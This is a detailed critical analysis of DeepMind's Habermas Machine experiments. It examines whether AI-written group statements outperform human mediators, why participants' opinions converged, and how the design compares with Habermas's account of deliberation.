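Selection could raise endorsement by finding the draft that best fits a particular group, or the one that almost anyone would like best. Bakker and colleagues wrote that they did not know exactly why people preferred the prototype's statements. Selection raised ratings of quality as well as agreement, so the selected statements may simply have been more sensible or better written.

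The test that left out some participants' opinions showed that fit plays some role, but not how much selection contributes to that fit. The prototype's reward model also predicted people's choices better than several simple rules, including always picking the longest statement or the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion. But it could have done so partly by recognizing good writing.

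Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by running the simulated election with opinions from a different group that had answered the same question. If endorsement barely fell, the election would mostly be selecting statements with general appeal.

### The comparison with human mediators

The ablations compare the machine with weaker versions of itself. To compare it with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six, with 439 participants in all, and randomly chose one member of each group to be the mediator. The other members wrote their opinions as usual, then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. There was no critique round.

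The mediators received training in writing effective group statements. They also earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement, and these bonuses could add roughly 50% to their base pay. This gave them the same objective as the machine, to write something the group would endorse.

Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of their choices and the mediator's in 44%. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* instead reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements, which is a different claim because the same person could make several choices. A statistical model that accounted for these repeated choices estimated a 57.5% chance that the machine's statement would be preferred, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.5 to 61.4%.

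The machine's statements had a similar advantage in the ratings. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were higher for the machine's statements than for the mediators', by 36% for endorsement and 54% for quality. For example, if half of the endorsement ratings for the mediators' statements were "agree" or above, about 58% of those for the machine's statements would be.

The machine did better, but the mediators still won almost half the time, and they were competing against the full system, which chose from 16 drafts. The machine's lead in endorsement was 0.31 on the log-odds scale, and selection was worth 0.12 to 0.26 on that scale in the prototype. Subtracting suggests that a machine without selection would have led by only 0.05 to 0.19. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different systems and different participants. If selection mattered more in 2024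 than in 2022, as the designers suggest in their summary, the lead without it would be even smaller.

#### Length

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105. The researchers had anticipated the difference in length and used several pilot tests to find ways to get mediators to write more, but a gap of about 20% remained.

The machine's advantage in endorsement remained after controlling for length. Length also affected the rankings behind the 56% figure, but the article's main text reports no such result for them, so some of the six-point margin over an even split may come from length.

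#### What outside judges thought

The researchers also asked 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions to rate the statements on nine aspects of quality. Five people rated each statement. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to give the writer's own opinion. There was no detectable difference in ratings of whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarizing.

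Clarity and informativeness are the most secure of these results (p = 0.001). The other three differences have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. One or two such results can appear by chance among nine tests, and the usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The article also describes no control for length in the judges' ratings, and a longer statement has more room to be informative.

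According to the summary at the front of the *Science* article, outside judges rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness." This is hard to reconcile with the finding on fair summaries. The phrase may refer to the judges' view that the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. That is closer to impartiality, and a statement can be impartial in this sense while leaving out the minority. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues used the narrower description, writing that people perceived the machine's statements as more impartial than the mediators'.

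The judges thought the system better captured what the majority wanted, but they did not find it better at including everyone else. One would expect this from a system that picks the draft most likely to win a vote.

### How much does it matter that the mediators were amateurs?

One objection is that the experiment did not include professional mediators. The researchers chose mediators at random from each group, so they were not necessarily the group's best writers. Groups would probably have done better if they had picked their own mediators.

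Results from the prototype suggest that the machine's advantage depends on the quality of the human writing it is compared with. Its statements beat the average opinion from another group member 78% of the time, but when Bakker and colleagues compared each person's favorite statement with their favorite opinion, the prototype won only 65% of the time, and 59.5% on new topics. In the later experiment, the machine's share fell to 56% against human mediators, who were trying to find common ground, unlike the people who wrote those opinions. These figures come from different measures and versions of the system, so the decline is not a precise trend. Still, the margin over the amateur mediators is small enough that a skilled professional could plausibly close it.

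A professional mediator might not have had much chance to use their skills in the experiment. In a real dispute, a mediator can ask people what they meant, find out what they care about most and test a proposal before writing it down. The mediators in the experiment had only a few short paragraphs to work from and one attempt at a statement. Because the experiment compared two ways of summarizing opinions, it provides little evidence about whether the machine could replace a professional mediator.

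Tessler and colleagues accept that the mediators were not professionals. They argue that the machine's main promise is to be fast, fair and able to work at scale, rather than to mediate at a "superhuman" level. The machine writes statements within seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues added that human mediators are competitive in groups of up to five, but that no person could combine the opinions of twenty, a hundred or a thousand people.

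This is a reasonable reply, and for many uses cost will matter more than a few percentage points of preference. A hundred small groups would need a hundred human mediators, or a lot of time from a few. In the experiment, one person in every six served as a mediator.

A faster mediator shortens a round only a little, because participants spend most of its roughly 15 minutes reading, writing and rating. The experiments also never went beyond groups of five, so the argument about scale rests on what the system could do in principle.

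The designers' own example of successful public deliberation shows why speed may not be enough. Their 2026 paper opens with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, in which patients, experts and advocates took 20 years and many rounds of consultation to agree on a new formula for deciding who gets a transplant. This suggests that people can combine a great many views without a machine, though very slowly. Writing summaries also seems to have been only part of the work, since the participants had to balance medical urgency, age and fairness to different groups. A machine that summarized each round in seconds would have saved some of those years, but probably not most of them.

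Tessler and colleagues also suggest that a human facilitator could use the machine to draft statements and then edit them. Based on the ablations, a person could instead write several drafts and use the reward model to predict which one the group would prefer. Human mediators lacked this selection step in the experiment, so adding it would show how much of the machine's lead depended on it.

### What kind of advantage is it?

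If prediction and selection account for most of the endorsement, the machine's measured advantage comes mainly from aggregation. The simulated election selects the statement that best fits the opinions people wrote before reading anyone else's, so it can raise endorsement considerably without anyone reconsidering their opinion.

The prototype's statements on banning smoking in the home are a small example. Without selection, the fine-tuned model's statement supported a ban where children were present, and its ratings averaged "neutral." The selected statement rejected a ban and did not mention children, although two of the three opponents of a ban had raised the danger to them. Two of the opponents strongly agreed with it and the third somewhat agreed, while the one supporter of a ban somewhat disagreed. The selected statement was much more popular, but it gave the participants less to think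 about.

The ablations show which parts of the machine produce statements that people like, but not whether those parts affect what people think. Each group read statements from several versions of the system before rating its positions again at the end of the hour, so any change in those positions could have come from any of the versions. Better aggregation is still worth having, and the outside judges' ratings suggest that the machine offers more than popularity, since a clear and informative statement may help people understand a disagreement, although the ablations can't show whether it does.

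## Whether participants changed their minds, and why

The main evidence that participants changed their minds comes from the position statements, one-sentence claims they rated at the start and end of each hour-long session. Groups were less divided by the end. The reason is less clear, because several explanations fit the ratings and the experiments rule out only some of them.

### How far groups converged

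Tessler and colleagues summarized each group's ratings as its group agreement, the gap between the two sides, which is 60 percentage points for a group split four to one. Starting from that split, different changes of mind would have these effects:

| Change | New split | Group agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The dissenter moves to "somewhat agree" | 5 to 0 | 100 |
| The dissenter moves to "neutral" | 4 to 0 | 80 |
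| The dissenter softens from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" | 4 to 1 | 60 |
| One of the four moves to "somewhat disagree" | 3 to 2 | 20 |
| All five switch sides | 1 to 4 | 60 |

The measure counts only which side of neutral each person is on. It doesn't change when a strong opponent becomes a mild one, but it rises by 40 points when a mild opponent becomes a mild supporter.

Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first main cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. A single dissenter switching sides in one discussion out of five would produce a rise of eight points, even if nobody else moved. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort and by similar amounts in the other two. If all the additional unanimous groups had started split four to one, they would account for about six of the first cohort's 8.6 points. Much of the effect may therefore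 come from lone dissenters joining the majority.

Participants also reported in a survey after each question whether they had changed their minds. They said they had moved "closer to the group opinion" in 30.1% of rounds, had not changed in 60.3%, and had changed in some other way in 4.6%. In a group of five, 30.1% is about one and a half people per question, far more than the net number who changed sides. Most of those who reported moving probably stayed on the same side of neutral.

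The survey also asked participants which text best expressed their current perspective. They chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%. If these figures cover the same rounds as the ones above, then in at least 27% of rounds a participant reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text to their own. This looks like successful aggregation, since the statement apparently expressed what these people already thought better than they had. They may still have reflected, because a person can examine a view carefully and keep it.

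### Reading opinions without a mediator

A group statement includes other people's views, so participants might have converged simply because they learned what the others thought. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups. These participants wrote opinions as usual but then rated one another's opinions instead of group statements.

Their group agreement did not rise. The estimated change was −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 2, so the experiment could have detected a rise of eight points. The two conditions also differed significantly when compared directly (p = 0.006).

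People can converge just by answering the same question twice, but this control is good evidence that repetition doesn't explain the eight points. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two large online deliberations whose control groups only filled in the survey at the start and end. Opinions in the control groups moved closer together on nearly every question. The typical fall in variance, a measure of how spread out opinions are, was 6.8% in one event and 5.8% in the other. DeepMind's participants also rated the position statements twice, but those who read only one another's opinions did not converge.

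The control is less useful for showing what mediation contributes, because the conditions differed in several other ways:

- The control had no critique round. Participants did not examine a text for faults or read a revised version, and they probably spent less time on each question.
- Nothing they read was presented as the view of the group. They could work out where most people stood, but only by comparing the opinions themselves.
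- They read short texts that each gave one person's view. Group statements were usually longer, combined several views and sometimes proposed an idea that nobody in the group had written.
- The researchers recruited them as a separate cohort, so differences between the participants could also have played a part.

The experiment with human mediators bears on the first of these differences. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. That experiment had no critique round either, so groups can apparently converge without one. The forum explainer *habermas machine* also reports that the human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did.

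Tessler and colleagues think that the convergence may therefore come from caucus mediation itself rather than from anything special about the AI. But participants in those rounds had read both the machine's statement and the human mediator's, and either could have influenced them. The researchers also selected rounds in which the group preferred the human's statement, and such groups may differ from others in ways that make them easier to bring together.

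Participants in the control condition silently read four other people's opinions. They could not answer one another, ask questions or respond to objections, though the summary at the front of the *Science* article says they "directly exchanged views, unmediated." The experiment therefore doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than talking does. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that deliberating is likely to matter more than exposure to other people's deliberation, which may have little effect on highly polarized issues. By that reasoning, a moderated conversation among the same five people would have been a stronger comparison for the machine than silent reading.

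### The virtual citizens' assembly

In the main cohorts, different groups discussed different questions, so the results show whether members of a group moved toward each other but not whether separate groups moved in the same direction. The virtual citizens' assembly allowed that comparison because all 200 participants discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. They heard no expert testimony, so any common movement came from what they wrote and read in the sessions.

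Group agreement rose significantly here too. In exploratory analyses, the researchers found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
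| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum (p < 0.001 for both). The researchers call the other three shifts more marginal (p < 0.05). With nine questions, there was a fair chance of getting at least one such result by luck.

On free childcare from birth, opposition rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could easily be due to chance. Views on Brexit did not change. When asked about polarized topics like Brexit at a public event in 2025, Tessler said that the shifts were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

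The Brexit result suggests that participants did not simply agree with whatever the machine wrote. It isn't evidence for reflection over conformity, though, because people who have argued about a subject for years are unlikely to change their minds through either one.

The assembly also had no control group. Many participants might have changed their views on prisons after an hour of writing about the subject on their own. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how conversations with language models affect people's policy views, addressed this problem by randomly assigning about a quarter of its participants to chat with the model about travel instead of policy. This control group was especially important because half of the topics concerned people's interactions with chatbots, and merely using one could have changed participants' views. In the assembly, some groups could have used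 the Habermas Machine on unrelated questions and then rated the same nine positions.

### Four explanations

The ratings could have shifted because people understood the issue better, because they went along with a text that represented the group, because they moved toward the majority view, or because the model was biased toward one side. More than one of these explanations could be true, even for the same person.

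#### Better understanding

Participants' reports support this explanation. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that participants often said they had learned more about the issue and other people's viewpoints.

But people can be wrong about what a process has done for them. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people discussed by text how to divide real money among charities. Participants consistently preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because they found them more inclusive. However, neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal, and the facilitators did not significantly improve consensus. The Habermas Machine does not take part in live discussions as these facilitators did, but the results are a reason to test people's knowledge instead of asking whether they learned something.

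The original study has a more objective analysis, which found that the more strongly a participant endorsed the final group statement, the more closely their later position reflected the initial positions of the others in their group. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But they did not randomly assign people to endorse a statement. Someone who is already moving toward the group's view will probably endorse the statement more and also end up closer to the others, even if the statement has no effect.

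If people changed their minds because they learned one another's reasons, the control groups that were shown individual opinions should have changed theirs too. Those opinions contained all the reasons that group members had written down, in their own words and probably in more detail than any summary. The machine's statements may have made the reasons easier to understand by organizing them or showing how they could fit together. The new compromises in some statements could also have changed minds.

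A study of spoken deliberation by Goyal and colleagues suggests how researchers could investigate why participants changed their minds. It used a language model to score 6,232 remarks from 116 discussion groups at American colleges and universities, rating support for each proposal from 0 to 2. Groups whose remarks scored one point higher on average shifted 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who had not spoken on the topic shifted by about 1.2 points. The relationship was stronger in groups that supported their remarks with more examples and anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference.

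The study can't show that the remarks caused the shifts, because participants had also read briefing materials that could have affected both the remarks and the shifts. But researchers could apply the same method to the Habermas Machine by scoring how well each group statement supports its claims. If better-supported statements shifted people's views more than equally popular statements with weaker reasoning, that would be evidence that people changed their minds partly because of the reasons given.

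#### Conformity to the group's statement

Group statements often begin with words like "we believe," and participants know the statements are meant to express common ground. Some may have moved toward a statement because it seemed to be what the group thought. Participants in the control condition read no such statement and did not converge, which fits this explanation well.

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues reported that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. Participants also rated their positions in private, so fear of disapproval is unlikely to explain much of any change in those positions. But people can also conform because they assume a view shared by others is probably right, which need not feel like pressure. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents with no official role as mediators could change whose expressions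 a group adopted, although no single interaction was coercive. From the outside, the resulting consensus could look much like one people had reached by themselves.

Participants may also have deferred to the machine because they thought it was neutral. In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised concerns about how perceived objectivity affected participants' evaluations. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people's trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that people who assume an AI's statement is fair may examine its substance less critically. But participants also converged in rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that trust in a machine is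 at most part of the explanation, at least if participants could tell which statement a person had written.

None of the published analyses tests conformity directly. An experiment could test it by giving everyone the same paragraph but telling some groups it was their own group's statement and others it was one person's summary. If people changed their views much more when told it was their group's statement, conformity would explain the difference.

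The existing data could also help show why participants changed their minds. Suppose five people rate a proposal 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and later rate it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Everyone has moved halfway to the average and kept their place in the order, which is what simple conformity might look like. But the group would end up with the same set of ratings if the person at 1 moved to 6, the person at 7 moved to 3, and the other three moved as before. The group would be just as united, but two people would have changed sides in opposite directions, which a general pull toward the middle can't explain.

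Goyal and colleagues measure the difference with Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), which is the share of pairs of people whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order reversed. In the example, τ is 1 if everyone keeps their place, and 0 in the second version, where 5 of the 10 pairs reverse. In the larger of the two online deliberations with control groups, the median τ was 0.25 for people who deliberated and 0.30 for people who only took the surveys. Deliberation reshuffled opinions somewhat more than repeating the survey did.

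The low figure for the survey-only group also shows how inconsistent people's answers are, so a low τ means little without a control. Researchers could compare τ for DeepMind's main cohorts with τ for the cohort that read individual opinions. More reshuffling in the main cohorts would suggest, but not prove, that some people had reconsidered the issue.

#### Drift toward the majority

Participants moved toward the majority on average. Of the 1,047 rounds in the main cohorts, 803 began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26%. Ratings also became more favorable to the majority's position overall. In the first cohort, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by about 68%.

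Majorities tended to grow, which is a sign that opinions really moved, because random inconsistency in people's answers would tend to shrink them. If five people answered by tossing a coin each time, the larger side would have at least three members the first time, and that same side would average two and a half the second time.

One possible cause of the shift toward the majority is that participants read several statements in a row that leaned that way. Tessler and colleagues tested this using the position axis from their study of minority influence, which scores each text by how far it leans toward one side. For each group, they calculated the fraction of statements on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups that saw a higher fraction of these statements did not move detectably further toward the majority (coefficient 0.058, standard error 0.07, p = 0.37).

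The researchers conclude that any movement toward the majority came from the content of the statements and not from mere exposure to the majority's view. Their test can't establish this, because it compares groups that saw different proportions of majority-leaning statements, and a participant may need only one statement to work out where the majority stands. Seeing more would then make little difference.

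The asylum result is better evidence that people weren't just following the majority. Only 39% of the assembly supported easier entry at the start, so opponents outnumbered supporters unless more than a fifth were neutral. If they did, drift toward the majority in each small group would usually have reduced support, but support rose to 51%. On prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, the side that gained support was already in the majority, so drift could explain those shifts.

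#### Bias in the model

If separate groups all move the same way, the model they share is an obvious possible cause. For example, the statements it wrote for every group could have favored easier asylum. The directions of the shifts are only slight evidence of a simple political bias. In British politics, the shifts on prisons, asylum, the minimum wage and net zero are more associated with the left, but the shifts toward encouraging national pride and opposing free childcare are not.

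Tessler and colleagues tested for bias in the assembly much as they had tested for majority drift. They calculated the fraction of each group's statements that fell on the "agree" side of its median opinion, then checked whether this fraction predicted the proportion of members who moved toward agreeing. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.15).

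A result like this can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The confidence interval, about −0.03 to 0.25, helps distinguish the two. If both quantities are fractions between 0 and 1, as the description suggests, a coefficient of 0.25 means that going from evenly balanced statements to statements that all favor agreement would move about 12% of participants, which is as large as the whole rise in support for easier asylum. If 75% of the statements favored agreement, the same coefficient would account for about half of the rise. The test therefore makes it unlikely that a mild bias explains the whole rise, but bias could still explain a good part of it.

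The small sample is the main reason the interval is so wide. The assembly had 200 people in groups of about five, which made only around 40 groups. If the true coefficient were 0.10, a study with a standard error of 0.07 would find a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time. It could reliably detect only a coefficient of about 0.20 or more. The majority test has a similar standard error and much the same problem.

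Errors in the position axis weaken both tests further. The axis only roughly measures where a text stands, and random errors in measuring how far a statement leans would make its effect look smaller than it is. A consistent bias could also be hard to detect by comparing groups. If the model leaned equally toward easier asylum in every group, the groups would not differ on that question.

The axis also measures only one kind of bias. A statement can fall exactly between the two sides and still give one of them the better arguments. Palomo Hernández points out that researchers disagree about what "bias" means. Some use it for inaccurate predictions, and others use it for any undesirable tendency, which even a perfectly accurate model could have.

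The summary of the *Science* article states that the shifts in participants' positions "were not attributable to biases in the AI." The main text more cautiously reports that the researchers saw no evidence of such an effect. A stronger test would deliberately give some groups statements that favor one side and other groups statements that favor the opposite side, then compare their later positions to show how easily the text can steer people.

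### What the experiments did not measure

The position ratings record participants' final positions but not how well they understood the issue, and the researchers did not test their knowledge before or after the sessions. This matters most for questions that depend heavily on facts, such as prison policy, because a confidently worded statement could move people toward a view based on a mistake.

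The experiments also did not measure the quality of participants' reasons. Participants wrote an opinion at the start of each round but not at the end. If they had written a second one, independent judges could have compared the two without knowing which came first, and assessed which gave better reasons, answered an objection or acknowledged a drawback. A participant's reasoning might have improved by this standard even if their rating stayed the same.

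Sætra asks whether participants gain a better understanding of opposing views, or whether the machine only finds wording that both sides can accept. One test would be to have participants state the other side's case, then ask people on that side whether they recognize it as their own. A reader's comment under *habermas machine* suggests a simpler test of how accurately people can predict the opinions of those who disagree with them. Neither test requires anyone to agree, so both could detect progress that a measure of group agreement would miss.

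The researchers also did not report whether any change lasted beyond the session. Others have studied whether deliberation has lasting effects, including Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* The citizens' assembly would have been a convenient place to check, because the same people attended three sessions, each a week apart. At the start of the third session, they could have rated the positions from the first one again in about a minute.

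## What is lost when participants never exchange reasons

Participants in a Habermas Machine session never have to answer one another, even if they change their minds. AI mediation can also let people talk directly. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a Stanford University platform where software moderates video deliberations. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators, including on whether "opposing arguments were considered." The DeepMind team chose instead to keep participants apart, which has benefits as well as costs.

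### What private mediation gains

Tessler and colleagues point out that in group discussion some people get more of a hearing than others, some exaggerate their views to gain influence, and loyalty to a group or a wish for approval can make people less willing to change their minds. They also cite mixed evidence on citizens' assemblies, which can make opinions more alike or more polarized and can lead to better or worse decisions. Comparing the machine with an ideal conversation would therefore be a mistake, because few groups ever have one.

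Private mediation avoids some of these problems. Nobody can interrupt, confident and shy people get the same five minutes and the same word limit, and every ranking counts equally. Someone who would be embarrassed to back down in front of allies can do it unseen. People who write well probably keep some advantage because they give the system more material, but they can't dominate the session.

Working in private also saves time, because only one person can speak at a time in a conversation. In a 15-minute discussion, five people can speak for an average of three minutes each, and 100 people for nine seconds each. With the machine, everyone writes at once. But each of the five people in the discussion would spend the other 12 minutes listening, so much of the time saved would have gone to hearing one another's reasons.

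### What Habermas asks of a discussion

Habermas's theory starts with what people commit themselves to when they make a claim. Someone who says that the government should fine non-voters implies that the relevant facts are true, that the policy is right and that they mean what they say. A listener can challenge any of these, and the speaker must then give a reason. In an essay on Habermas's theory of argumentation, Goodnight writes that such claims compete through "the force of the better argument." Habermas contrasts this with strategic action, in which people try to get their way by other means, such as threats, rewards or manipulation.

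Habermas argued that people who exchange reasons have to assume that the discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal voice, participants are sincere, and only the better argument moves anyone toward a conclusion. Real discussions never fully meet these conditions, but they are still a useful standard. People have less reason to trust a result if they discover that the process shut someone out or suppressed an argument.

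The Habermas Machine meets some of these demands much better than others:

| What Habermas asks | What happens in a session |
|---|---|
| The discussion excludes nobody with a relevant contribution | Groups have been small, but the method could probably include more people than a conversation can |
| Everyone has an equal voice | Everyone gets the same time, word limit and vote, but nobody can question another participant |
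| Participants are sincere | Privacy makes it easier to be candid, but nobody can probe what others write |
| Nothing coerces participants | Participants rarely report unwanted pressure, but they can't change the procedure |
| Speakers give reasons when challenged | Participants usually give a reason in their opinion, but nobody can ask them for a better one |
| People yield only to the better argument | Statements win on predicted and actual preferences |

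The machine does worst on the last two demands. Participants give their reasons to the machine rather than to each other. In a conversation, an objection puts pressure on somebody to defend, qualify or withdraw a claim. In a session, someone who favors fines never has to explain to a person on a low income why the fine would be fair. The critique round lets people challenge the group statement, but nobody in the group wrote it or has to defend it.

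The machine also selects statements by predicted rankings in a simulated election, not by the strength of their arguments. A strong argument that annoys most of the group will probably lose to a weaker one they like. This happens in conversation too, but the person with the strong argument can keep pressing it.

Habermas's standard may be too high for any practical procedure, but the machine also falls short of a more modest one. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* quotes a minimum definition of public deliberation that requires balanced factual information, diverse perspectives, and an opportunity to reflect on a range of views, discuss them freely and test competing moral claims. A standard session provides no factual information. Organizers can recruit a diverse group, as they did for the virtual citizens' assembly. Participants can reflect but not discuss, and they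 can test another person's claim only if it appears in a group statement.

Tessler accepted part of this criticism at a public event in 2025. Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helps people agree through reasoned argument or only refines common ground they already had. According to The GovLab, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested that hybrid systems could keep key elements of traditional discussion.

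### The values built into the design

Palomo Hernández argues that the designers treat their goals as neutral when those goals are political choices. The paper examines the values the designers use to judge deliberation, the choice of topics, the role of participants and the goal of agreement.

The designers say they value efficiency, fairness and scalability. Palomo Hernández calls their idea of fairness utilitarian because the system picks whatever best satisfies the group's preferences overall. This description fits the 2022 prototype better than the 2024 system, which uses only rankings. The deeper objection is that deliberation should give people room to ask what their preferences ought to be, and a different voting rule would not resolve that. The critique round gives participants a little of this room, since they can tell the system if their preferences have changed.

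In discussing the choice of topics, Palomo Hernández appeals to reflexivity, the principle that people must be able to challenge anything, including the procedure itself. One example question that the designers wrote for Chinchilla was whether it would be good to "further increase" corporate taxes. Palomo Hernández notes that "further" can imply they have already risen significantly. In a conversation, someone could point this out and the group could reword the question. A participant in a session could complain about the wording in an opinion or critique, but the question would stay the same. Organizers usually set the question for citizens' assemblies too, and Palomo Hernández acknowledges that many of the criticisms extend to other organized forms of deliberation.

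Palomo Hernández draws on Matteo Pasquinelli's theory that automation copies the division of labor, splitting a complex job into small, simple tasks. Participants supply opinions and ratings, and the machine combines them. Palomo Hernández concludes that the participant is a "political patient" and not a "political agent." This is somewhat overstated, since participants choose the winning statement and can ask for changes. But the machine does take over some of the most demanding work. To come up with the turnout proposal themselves, a member of the compulsory-voting group would have had to understand what one side wanted and what the other side objected to. Because the machine supplied the compromise, nobody in the group had to work that out.

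### Does the machine have to produce agreement?

Palomo Hernández mainly objects to the goal of consensus. A session always ends with a group statement, so it can't end with participants recognizing that their positions are irreconcilable. Habermas requires only that people be open to agreement, and Palomo Hernández notes that Habermas even described consensus as "unattainable" in 2022.

Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* also uses Habermas's theory to question the kind of agreement such a machine generates, though it accepts that AI can benefit deliberation. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as "communicative autonomy," which participants lack if they can't contest how a system represents their views.

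In a discussion, people first examine reasons and may then agree, whereas the machine predicts what people will accept and searches for wording that fits. Both processes could produce the same sentence, but the machine can do so without persuading anyone. Participants have some power to contest the wording in the critique round, but they can't find out why a revised statement doesn't address their objection.

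Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, a form of "settled disagreement." They take the term "common ground" partly from linguistics, where it means the information people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Five people divided over compulsory voting might all accept that turnout is too low and that fines would raise it, but still disagree about whether the state should force anyone to vote. A statement to that effect would give a later debate a useful starting point. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* takes a similar view, that deliberation needs common ground but not necessarily consensus.

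This is a good answer to the claim that a machine like this has to manufacture consensus. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues suggested that statements could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y," and a language model could certainly write them that way. But the answer is less convincing as a description of the experiments. The same paper says the original statements had the form "We believe ABC." The researchers measured endorsement by asking participants, "do you personally agree with this statement?", not whether it recorded a disagreement fairly. Outside judges did rate the fairness of the summaries, but the machine scored no better than the human mediators. The researchers also presented reduced division as a main result, although a perfect record of settled disagreement could leave a group as divided as before.

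Their analysis of the position axis doesn't settle the matter either. On that scale, 96% of group statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions, but a statement could fall there by reporting both sides or by taking a position between them.

Common ground also has to be mutual, meaning that each person accepts a claim and knows that the others accept it. In conversation, people show whether they accept a claim by agreeing, objecting or building on it. Participants in a session learn which statement won, but the published procedure doesn't mention showing them how the others rated it. Someone could therefore endorse the winning statement without knowing whether the others liked it or just disliked the alternatives more. Showing everyone the anonymous ratings would be an easy improvement.

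### The machine as part of a larger process

Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats its final statement as the end of the matter, whereas Habermas thinks that any outcome may be mistaken and must stay open to challenge. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that any real use should be part of a larger deliberative process, and acknowledged that the machine can't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate a discussion. In 2026 they added that its statements are proposals for people to criticize, refine, and approve or reject, not binding policies. Their position answers the objection about finality, provided that the institution using the machine follows it. The larger process could also address the worry about topics by letting participants choose the question.

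Making the machine part of a larger process does not by itself restore the exchange of reasons. If that process includes a proper discussion, people can answer one another, but then the discussion provides most of the deliberation and takes much of the time that the machine was supposed to save. If the process consists of expert briefings, a session with the machine and a vote, participants still never have to answer anyone's objection. The experiments tested the machine on its own, so they don't show how well either arrangement would work.

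Other critics worry about politics outside the session. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that treating technology as the solution to democracy's problems reinforces depoliticization, which turns political conflicts into technical problems, and disintermediation, which bypasses groups such as parties and unions that connect citizens with government. Palomo Hernández also suspects that Google has an interest in showing that AI is good for society, because this could weaken demands for regulation. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such a system.

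In *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik argue that preventing democratic erosion requires an equal focus on political institutions, electoral rules and the behavior of elites (quoted in Ball, *Critical mass*). Their commentary appeared in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine article and discussed three studies of individual behavior, including DeepMind's. A face-to-face discussion would have the same limitation, so their argument is not an objection to private mediation. A neighborhood association can still use the machine to draft a parking policy. But the argument does count against the larger hopes for the machine, because even an excellent group statement achieves little if the people in power ignore it.

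### Trust and respect

In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Sætra asks readers to imagine people in isolated pods who develop policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. Sætra thinks it would be wrong to call this deliberation, because deliberation is a social process that involves trust, empathy and mutual respect. On this view, the most meaningful democratic work happens through the disagreements and emotional reactions that the machine avoids, because they help people understand one another's values. Sætra also points out that the researchers never measured whether participants' attitudes toward one another changed.

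The criticism of the measurements is fair, but the claim about friction needs more evidence. People who argue can learn why an issue matters to someone else, or they can become convinced that the other side is hostile. The experiments didn't measure participants' attitudes toward each other, so they can't show whether the machine, by avoiding friction, prevented more understanding than resentment or the reverse.

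Tessler and colleagues say the loss of trust and empathy matters more for some purposes than for others. Resolving a conflict may require trust, while a business or political group may mainly need to agree on a text. They consider it an open question whether personal relationships are necessary for a good proposal or for its long-term acceptance. They warn that a policy people support in principle may be hard to carry out if those people don't trust one another. They also argue that organizers should consider people who are affected by a decision but don't take part in the discussion. Building trust among 50 participants may do little for thousands of others, and a digital process could include more of them.

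This is a reasonable trade-off in a national consultation, where most participants will never meet. It looks worse for some of the other uses Tessler and colleagues propose, such as neighborhood associations and school boards. Members of these groups have to keep working together after the decision, so they may need a good relationship more than a well-written statement.

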